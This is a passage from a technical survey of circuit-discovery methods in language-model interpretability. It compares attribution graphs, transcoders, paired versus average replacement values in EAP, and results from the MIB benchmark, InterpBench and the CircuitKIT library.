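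An effect of 1.2 also means that the target's input would fall by 1.2 if the source's activation were zero. Zero is easier to defend as a baseline for a transcoder feature than for a head, because a transcoder feature is inactive on most text. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, about 88 of the 10 million features were active on a typical token.

### Error nodes

A transcoder never reproduces an MLP exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with transcoders, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only 50 per cent of cases. They excluded easy predictions, on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident.

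To study a particular prompt, they therefore calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's output at each position, and add it back as a constant. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph. An error node affects later features but has no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what caused the error.

On some prompts, error nodes hide the mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with erratic capitals and scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

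A complete graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues convert each node's incoming edges to shares that sum to 1, ignoring their signs. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Unlike the step-by-step threshold in information flow routes, this method reduces the influence of a node at the far end of a long, weak chain. It also keeps features that suppress others. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence, usually a tenth of all nodes.

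### Tests by intervention

Adding the errors back as constants makes the replacement model's output on the prompt exactly the same as the original model's. These constants would make up for any mistake in the replacement, so the matching output is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features inside the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

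In one test, they removed each feature in turn and measured the change in the features downstream. Across 20 prompts, the Spearman rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to image-generation models, reports a similar test on three models, with median correlations of 0.69, 0.64 and 0.57.

Another test applied the same change to the original model and the replacement, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The match became much worse over further layers, so a single edge in an attribution graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

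The case studies gave more intuitive results. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

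These case studies were fairly lenient tests. The researchers often changed whole groups of features at once, pushed them to negative values instead of zero, and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on the next almost certain to match the graph. As they point out, the later, indirect effects are the informative test.

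### Unexplained attention

Fixing the attention weights is a serious limitation, because the graph then shows what a head moves but not why the head attends to that position. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

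IOI should be difficult for the same reason, since the S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Movers attend. An attribution graph could show that a Name Mover copied "Mary" but leave out why it attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing part by explaining attention scores in terms of features. Before the softmax, an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a feature at the query's position and a feature at the key's. These terms include the cross terms that CD-T assigns to the background.

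In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer. Moving those features to another option made the model answer with that option.

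To trace individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. Their method also explains each position's score separately, but the softmax weighs the scores against each other, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low. Because of error nodes, they could not find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

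A different solution is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to remove most of its attention connections. On ten graphs for IOI, greater-than and other tasks, explaining 90 per cent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may solve the task differently from the original.

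### The data behind a single-prompt graph

Information flow routes need only the model and one prompt. An attribution graph also takes one prompt, but someone must first train transcoders on a large body of general text. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 16 billion for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The training only has to happen once per model, and researchers can download trained transcoders for several open models.

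The corpus determines which features the graph can contain, although it doesn't supply replacement values. If the corpus has little text like the prompt, more of the computation ends up in error nodes, as probably happened with the scrambled request. Repeated text can add a feature that doesn't correspond to anything in the model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a simple network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder devoted a feature to it, although the network treated that input like any other. A graph that used this feature would wrongly show that the network had memorised the input. Olah presents the result as preliminary.

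The pressure to use few features can also distort the steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use penalizes such shortcuts less than separate features for each layer, because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would count as 4.

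One prompt may also be too few to identify the behaviour. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire built an attribution graph from the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It found features that favoured large numbers, as expected, but one of the strongest did so almost regardless of the start year. Another affected the output only when the start year ended in 11, and others favoured even numbers or multiples of five. The researchers needed about 100 more prompts, with other start years, to interpret the features. They suggest that combining several prompts when selecting features might give a cleaner circuit.

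Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as execution traces in a review of circuit research. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A paired method that averages over a dataset is more likely to find the general procedure, although it may combine several procedures into one circuit.

### Machinery shared by both prompts

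A single-prompt method has no corrupted prompt to compare against, so it returns the components that the model uses on almost any text along with those specific to the task. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path in the graph runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from the name to features for basketball.

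Suppose that these paths and some general features for grammar and position contribute to the logit for "basketball" as follows, and that the corrupted prompt names a tennis player. The numbers are invented:

| Source | Jordan prompt | Tennis prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for sports in general | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Features for Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Grammar and position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
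| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 |

A paired method would find only the second row. An attribution graph would include all three, so someone would have to decide whether grammar and position belong in a circuit for recalling facts about athletes.

Supporters of single-prompt methods can reply that all three rows are part of how the model produces the answer. Ferrando and Voita consider their method more informative than patching for this reason. In the interventions on the real graph, suppressing either the sports features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the logit for "basketball", which supports this view. A circuit without the first path would not explain why the model names a sport.

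The reply is right about what produces the output, but what belongs to the behaviour depends on which contrast we want to explain. The features for sports in general are irrelevant to why the model answered "basketball" instead of "tennis", because they would have supported either answer, but they are essential to why it answered "basketball" instead of "Chicago". Researchers who use a corrupted prompt choose the contrast before the search, while those who use a single-prompt method leave the choice until they interpret the graph.

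The person who simplifies a pruned graph has a lot of freedom. The graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features by hand and left out parts that they considered necessary but boring, such as features that indicate a maths problem. They did not measure how well the simplified graphs account for the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit, while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

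Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more systematic option, comparing related prompts and excluding the features that are active on all of them. This would remove general-purpose features, but on clean IOI prompts it would also remove a feature that signals only that a name has repeated, just as averaging over clean prompts does. Subtracting the results for ABC prompts, as Ferrando and Voita did, would keep that feature. Because the subtraction comes after the search, a researcher can try several contrasts and keep the full result for the original prompt.

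Some parts of a mechanism are inactive on the prompt being studied, which makes them hard to find without a second prompt for comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. On a question about Michael Jordan these features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and they expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses.

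## One attribution method with paired, average and learned replacement values

EAP multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations, one of which comes from a clean prompt. The other can come from a matched corrupted prompt, an average over many prompts, or a constant found by training. IBCircuit, CD-T and attribution graphs differ from EAP in so many ways that we can learn little about the effect of paired prompts by comparing them with it. Mueller and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in the MIB benchmark by running EAP with all three replacement values and keeping the rest of the method the same.

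### Learning the replacement value

The learned constant comes from optimal ablation, in which Li and Janson replace a component's output with the fixed value that minimizes the average difference between the ablated model's output and the full model's output on the task prompts. They start from the component's mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

In an invented example, a head outputs 2 on half the prompts and 8 on the other half. The rest of the model turns the head's output x into min(x, 4), so the model's answer is either 2 or 4. We measure damage as the average squared error in the answer. The corrupted prompt in each pair makes the head output the other value.

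| Replacement value | Head's output | Answer | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Corrupted prompt | 8 instead of 2, or 2 instead of 8 | 4 instead of 2, or 2 instead of 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Learned constant | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Without the head's information, the model can do no better than answer 3 every time, which gives a loss of 1. Li and Janson would attribute the rest of the loss in the zero and mean rows to spoofing.

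They prove that no replacement value chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. The proof does not cover matched corrupted prompts, because these share most of their words with the clean prompt and can pass on information about it.

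The learned constant gave results close to those from pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP in several ways and compared the resulting component rankings with the ranking from corrupted prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for learned constants, 0.825 for means over clean prompts and 0.590 for zeros.

Optimal ablation needs only clean prompts and the model's outputs on them, not prompt pairs or answer labels. Like ablation with a mean over clean prompts, it misses any head whose output is the same on all of them, because the best constant is that same output and the replacement changes nothing.

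For whole circuits, the best constant for one component depends on which other components are removed. ACDC and EAP would have to retrain the constants for every candidate circuit, which would take too much compute. Li and Janson therefore learn the constants together with a mask over the edges. With learned constants, their 1,000-edge circuits on IOI had a KL divergence 32 per cent lower than with corrupted prompts and 62 per cent lower than with means.

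They also found that the manual IOI circuit looks nearly optimal under this measure. The best circuit of the same size did only 29 per cent less damage than the manual one, whereas under the other kinds of ablation even smaller circuits did 84 to 85 per cent less. Li and Janson count this in favour of learned constants because, they argue, the manual circuit probably contains the important components. That is reasonable but somewhat circular, since researchers also use ablation to judge whether the manual circuit is right. The damage may also be lower because constants trained on the task can supply whatever all its prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, leaving less for the circuit to compute.

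### Models, tasks and two scores

MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's design and the results of a research competition built on it. Besides IOI, the tasks are addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), split into an easy and a harder set. An MCQA prompt states, for example, that a box is brown and then asks what colour it is. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if it gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right.

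Each method ranks the edges or nodes, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build nine circuits containing between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the model. It measures each circuit's faithfulness with matched corrupted prompts and plots faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

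An invented curve with fewer points shows how they differ:

| Share of edges | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, CPR is 1.05 and CMD is 0.27. In CPR, circuits that do better than the model offset those that do worse, while CMD penalizes both. CPR suits finding the components that help a model perform well, and CMD suits explaining what the model does.

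Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the edges take up only about a hundredth of the plot's width, although they are the ones someone could hope to understand. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 until they include half the model, and faithfulness then rises in a straight line to the full model's value of 1. CPR is then 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. Random circuits in the benchmark have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, which fits this calculation.

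### Where pairs help

The table gives CMD first and CPR second for each method. The first three result columns show ordinary EAP, and the last shows EAP-IG with corrupted prompts and interpolated input embeddings.

| Task and model | EAP, average | EAP, learned constant | EAP, corrupted prompt | EAP-IG, corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 1.85 |
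| IOI, Qwen | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.25 / 0.68 | – | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.04 / 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.04 / 0.98 | – | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.07 / 0.35 | – | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.99 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.20 / 0.33 | – | 0.08 / 1.49 | 0.06 / 1.64 |
| MCQA, Llama | 0.16 / 0.13 | – | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 1.05 |
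| ARC easy, Gemma | 0.22 / 0.26 | – | 0.04 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 1.53 |
| ARC easy, Llama | 0.28 / 0.34 | – | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 1.04 |
| ARC harder, Llama | 0.20 / 0.80 | – | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.98 |

EAP matched the full model more closely with corrupted prompts than with average replacement values in all 11 rows. The average CMD fell from 0.19 to 0.08. The drop was largest for IOI in GPT-2 and only 0.02 or 0.03 for the harder ARC questions in Llama and for IOI in Qwen and Llama. The average CPR roughly doubled, from 0.47 to 0.93, but corrupted prompts lowered CPR for IOI in both Qwen and Llama.

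The CPR of 0.26 on Qwen is about what circuits that do nothing would get. This failure probably comes from EAP's use of a single gradient rather than from the prompt pairs, since actually patching each edge with corrupted prompts gave 1.21 on the same task and model, and EAP-IG gave 1.63.

The same row has a respectable CMD of 0.15 but a CPR of only 0.26. The two metrics must have been computed on different circuits, because on the same circuits CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which is 0.74 here. The circuits for CPR probably contain the edges with the highest positive scores, while those for CMD contain the edges with the highest absolute scores.

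Using paired instead of average replacement values lowered the average CMD by 0.12, while changing the gradient from EAP to EAP-IG lowered it by less than 0.01. The gradient change had the larger effect on CPR, raising it by 0.63, compared with 0.46 for paired values. Small differences in individual rows deserve little weight, particularly for MCQA, which has only 50 prompts in each test set.

Learned constants gave mixed results on the three tasks where Mueller and colleagues tried them. On IOI, the constants matched the full model no better than averages did. On MCQA in Qwen, they closed most of the gap between averages and pairs in CMD but none of it in CPR. This is disappointing after the correlation of 0.907, but Li and Janson actually removed each component, while EAP only estimates the effect of removing it. In the min(x, 4) example, the slope is 0 whenever the head outputs 8, so EAP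 gives the head a score of 0 on those prompts whichever constant we choose. Mueller and colleagues also fitted each constant with only its own component ablated, so their version lacks the joint training that produced Li and Janson's best circuits.

### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe. The entries mostly improved how existing scores are combined or selected. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that interpolates the embeddings and one that interpolates the activations. They also used EAP-IG scores to initialise edge pruning, which learns a mask. Compared with EAP-IG on embeddings, combining all four methods raised CPR on IOI from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen, but did not improve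 CMD in either model. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favour the right name far more strongly than the full model does, so the gain is much more useful for finding helpful components than for explaining GPT-2.

Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected after scoring. They found that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, and they dropped edges whose sign was unstable under resampling. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and replaced the usual greedy selection with an integer linear program. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping the unstable edges acts as regularisation. The method had a CMD of 0.04 or less on arithmetic, on IOI in all four models and on the easy ARC questions in Gemma. On MCQA in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

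The third entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: IPE* (Brunello, Sassella and Carman, 2025), also tested pairs directly. It scored whole paths through the model, once by removing a path's effect and once by replacing it with the effect the corrupted prompt would have produced. Using the corrupted prompt worked better in GPT-2, but there was no significant difference in Qwen. The Qwen result is only weak evidence that pairs don't matter, because the method hardly worked there. Its CMD on IOI was 0.57, compared with 0.02 in GPT-2.

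### Scoring with the same corruption

All these scores come from testing circuits with matched corrupted prompts. When EAP uses pairs, it estimates the effect of the same kind of replacement that the benchmark makes, though on different prompts. When it uses averages, it estimates the effect of a different replacement. Mueller and colleagues describe the advantage of pairs as expected.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two edges each add half their value to the logit difference. One edge signals that a name has appeared twice, and the other responds to the topic of the sentence. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name but keeps the topic.

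| Edge | Clean value | Corrupted value | Average over clean prompts | Loss with corrupted value | Loss with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Topic | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

If the circuit can have only one edge, EAP with pairs keeps the first edge and EAP with averages keeps the second. Each method's circuit loses less than the other when both are scored with that method's replacement values. With corrupted values, the paired circuit loses nothing and the other loses 2.0. With averages, the paired circuit loses 1.5 and the other loses nothing.

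Whether this happens in real models is an empirical question. Miller and colleagues did not show one discovery method overtaking another when the ablation changes, but their experiments make it plausible. They list six choices behind any ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
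- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies all differed from one another in at least one of these choices. Miller and colleagues then held a published circuit fixed and varied the choices. For the IOI circuit, node ablation with values from single ABC prompts gave systematically lower faithfulness than node ablation with values averaged over ABC prompts. Ablating every position also lowered faithfulness. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher figure than averaging before taking the percentage.

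The clearest case is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything was ablated, the model was right about a third of the time with mean activations, as expected from guessing, but never with activations from corrupted prompts. This is because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from another sport, which pushes the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0 per cent with corrupted activations, but did far better with means. MIB's corrupted prompts likewise push the model towards a different answer, so a circuit that does well on the benchmark works despite misleading information as well as missing information. That is a harder test, but not the only reasonable one.

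Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers choose an ablation. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation over ABC prompts is appropriate if the circuit should only select between the names. On this view, MIB's scores are valid for the question its pairs define. To test whether paired values find better circuits or only match the test better, researchers could score every circuit three times, once with each replacement value. If circuits found with pairs still scored best when the test used averages, the case for pairs would be much stronger.

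### Models with a known circuit

One test in MIB, reported in the first column of its results, avoids this problem. It measures how well each method recovers the edges of a known circuit, so scoring involves no ablation. A random ranking scores 0.44, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP, average | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned constant | 0.77 |
| EAP, corrupted prompt | 0.73 |
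| EAP-IG on embeddings, corrupted prompt | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations, corrupted prompt | 0.81 |

Pairs have no advantage here, and plain EAP does slightly worse with them. This gives limited support to the suspicion that part of their advantage elsewhere comes from the scoring. The support is limited because MIB includes only five models in total, so this column apparently covers one small transformer, and a difference of 0.05 could easily go the other way in another.

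The known circuit comes from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of transformers built for testing such methods. Transformers compiled from a program have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. During training, they took a component's activation from one input, inserted it into a run on another input, and required the output to change as it would in the original program.

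With this alone, components outside the intended circuit could still perform part of the computation, because training never tested them. So the researchers also required that replacing those components' activations not change the output. The resulting collection has 86 models, including one with six layers of four heads each that performs a simplified version of IOI.

Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC did clearly better than learning a mask over nodes, a difference that earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not shown. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. The researchers noticed that the gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because training had continued until every intervention gave the right result. This may explain EAP's poor results. They cite the version of EAP-IG that interpolates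 activations, which also did best in MIB's column.

They regard the collection as a minimum standard because they think a method that fails on small models with one task each will not succeed on large ones. The small gradients give reason to doubt this. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench but matched GPT-2 on IOI almost as well as any method in MIB. Failure on these models may reflect how they were trained more than how a method will do on a language model.

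The known circuits also depend on the replacement value. Gupta and colleagues trained the models by swapping activations between inputs. When they then replaced activations with means, only components in the circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros, components outside it did too. Training had only made the outside components constant over the task's inputs, and replacing them with zeros removes that constant. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Because the training used swaps, one might have expected this test to favour corrupted prompts over averages, so their lack of any advantage is more notable.

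### Many perfect circuits

InterpBench has a true circuit to compare against because its training prevents the rest of the network from contributing, which ordinary training does not do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit. They deleted everything outside each circuit and ran what remained as a separate network.

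Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. When they read each one as a sequence of logic gates, with every neuron's activity standing for 0 or 1, they found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. They also took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps under intervention, but this did not give a unique explanation either. Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, in 159 different places altogether.

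Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so a language model, which has to fit many tasks into its weights, might have fewer readings for each. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

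Some of these circuits presumably differ only by an unnecessary edge, so the counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. Choosing the smallest circuit removes such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that it still did not leave a single explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation. The test is also easier than the ones for language models, because a circuit passes if it computes the right output by itself, even if the parts left out matter to the full network. A knockout test would reject a circuit if an equally good one remained outside it.

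Whether several perfect circuits are a problem depends on what they are used for. Méloux and colleagues accept that any of them may be good enough for predicting or controlling a model. A high faithfulness score is not enough to establish how the model computes its answer, because circuits that imply different explanations can all score highly. Low overlap with a manual circuit doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong either. When EAP returns different circuits with paired and average replacement values, both may reproduce the behaviour.

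## Six algorithms compared on the same tasks

The MIB benchmark kept the attribution method fixed and varied the replacement value. Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs instead ran six complete algorithms on the same task in CircuitKIT, the library they released in July 2026. Four are paired methods (EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP and ACDC) and two are clean-only (IBCircuit and CD-T). They present the experiments as checks that the library works and do not claim a general ranking. Their results are still among the few that directly compare paired and clean-only methods.

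### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Each algorithm scored the 156 nodes of GPT-2 small (144 heads and 12 MLPs) on 256 IOI prompts. The researchers kept the top 70 per cent, or about 109 nodes, and tested the resulting circuit on 256 evaluation prompts. Patching recovery is the circuit's faithfulness when everything outside it has corrupted activations. Zero-ablation faithfulness uses the same formula and baseline but sets everything outside the circuit to zero. For the comparison with the manual circuit, the researchers counted how many of 15 heads from that circuit were among each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked nodes.

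| Algorithm | Prompts needed | Patching recovery | Zero-ablation faithfulness | Recall of manual heads | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Pairs | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | Pairs | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | Pairs | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 140 |
| ACDC | Pairs | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | Clean only | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 63 |
| CD-T | Clean only | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25 |

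All four paired methods did better under patching than under zero ablation, while both clean-only methods did better under zero ablation. We would expect this if methods do best on tests that resemble their own search. For example, EAP drops components whose output is the same on both prompts. Patching barely changes these components, but zero ablation deletes them. This fits the suspicion that paired methods' advantage in MIB came partly from the scoring. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run of six methods, and because IBCircuit substitutes noise and CD-T substitutes a mean, neither of which is the same as zero.

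Circuits that leave out the Negative Name Movers often have a faithfulness above 1, yet no faithfulness score in the paper exceeds 1.000, and many equal it exactly. The software may therefore cap scores at 1, which would give a circuit that overshoots the full model the same score as one that matches it.

ACDC's poor result probably comes mainly from how the library converts its output, not from its search. ACDC selects edges, which the library has to turn into a ranking of nodes and cut at a fixed size. The top 15 nodes included all twelve heads of layer 10, which looks more like a tie in the ranking than a mechanism. Seth and colleagues also blame the conversion.

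IBCircuit's patching recovery of 0.49 is surprisingly low, because Bian and colleagues found nearly normal performance in circuits of about this size. The library's loss replaces the original KL divergence with a term that "preserves task performance", and its circuits may leave out some MLPs, which the original node version always kept. Either difference could explain the lower score, so the result applies to this implementation more than to IBCircuit in general.

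### Circuits with 70 per cent of the model

High faithfulness is much less informative for these large circuits than for small ones. A circuit of 109 nodes can contain all 26 heads of the manual IOI circuit and all 12 MLPs, with room for 71 other heads. To score well, an algorithm only has to keep the important components out of the 47 lowest-ranked nodes, and the order of the other 109 doesn't matter.

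A demonstration elsewhere in the paper suggests how much circuit size matters. EAP-IG's IOI circuit had 46 nodes there, about 30 per cent of the model. It scored 0.97 under patching but only 0.33 under zero ablation, where the larger circuit scored 0.70. The two runs may also have differed in other settings.

A circuit's score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of random circuits of the same size. Seth and colleagues made this comparison for EAP-IG, which they ran on IOI and greater-than in six models. The table shows the results for IOI.

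| Model | Patching recovery | Zero-ablation faithfulness | Circuit's score divided by random circuits' score | Overlap between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 3.4 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 7.2 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | – | 0.86 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 0.88 |

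In Gemma, random circuits did almost as well as EAP-IG's circuit. In Qwen they scored zero or less (shown as a dash in the table), as they did in all six models on greater-than. So keeping 70 per cent of the nodes is not always enough. But a random circuit can fail because it omits one indispensable component, such as an early MLP. An algorithm can beat it by keeping a few such components, even if it ranks the others poorly.

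The last column gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from three samples of prompts. Two random selections of 70 per cent of the nodes would have an index of about 0.54, which is effectively the baseline. In GPT-2 small, an index of 0.80 means that two circuits shared about 97 of their 109 nodes. Méloux and colleagues found much lower overlaps, but some of their circuits had only a few edges, so the results don't conflict.

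Smaller units made zero ablation more damaging. In Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues repeated the IOI search over individual neurons, again keeping 70 per cent. EAP's patching recovery fell only from 0.96 to 0.89, but its zero-ablation faithfulness fell from 0.22 to −0.35. The isolated EAP circuit had a logit difference of −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so on average it gave the wrong name the higher logit. EAP-IG kept a patching recovery of 1.00, and its zero-ablation faithfulness fell from 0.35 to 0.24.

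### CD-T and the manual heads

CD-T's recall of 0.00 seems to contradict Hsu and colleagues, whose average ROC AUC for recovering manual heads was 97 per cent. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Hsu and colleagues | Seth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components ranked | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Measure | ROC AUC, averaged over three tasks | Recall among the top 15 nodes on IOI |
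| Manual IOI heads | 26 | 15 |
| Background part of a head's output | Mean over ABC prompts | Not specified |
| Search | Backwards in rounds, with scores adjusted for each layer | One score per component, with no rounds described |

The MLPs account for most of the gap. CD-T ranked all twelve of GPT-2 small's MLPs in its top fifteen. The manual list contains only heads, so an MLP can never count as a match, however much the model depends on it. That left three places for heads, so recall could be at most 0.20. Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking only heads.

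None of the three remaining heads was on the list either, but the ROC AUC can still be high. It is the probability that a random manual head ranks above a random other head. The 26 manual heads and 118 others form 3,068 such pairs. If three of the others ranked above every manual head and the rest of the order were perfect, only 78 pairs would be wrong, and the ROC AUC would be 97.5 per cent.

But the different measures don't explain everything. When Hsu and colleagues traced the circuit back from the logits, the Name Movers were among the most relevant heads, while in the library's version other heads ranked first.

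One possible reason is the choice of mean. Seth and colleagues describe CD-T as needing only clean inputs, so the library presumably doesn't average over ABC prompts. They don't specify what it uses instead, in either the paper or its appendix of experimental protocols, so readers would have to check the released code. A mean over clean IOI prompts should not hide the Name Movers, because they copy different names on different prompts. A background of zero could favour MLPs with large constant outputs, if the score measures size and not direction.

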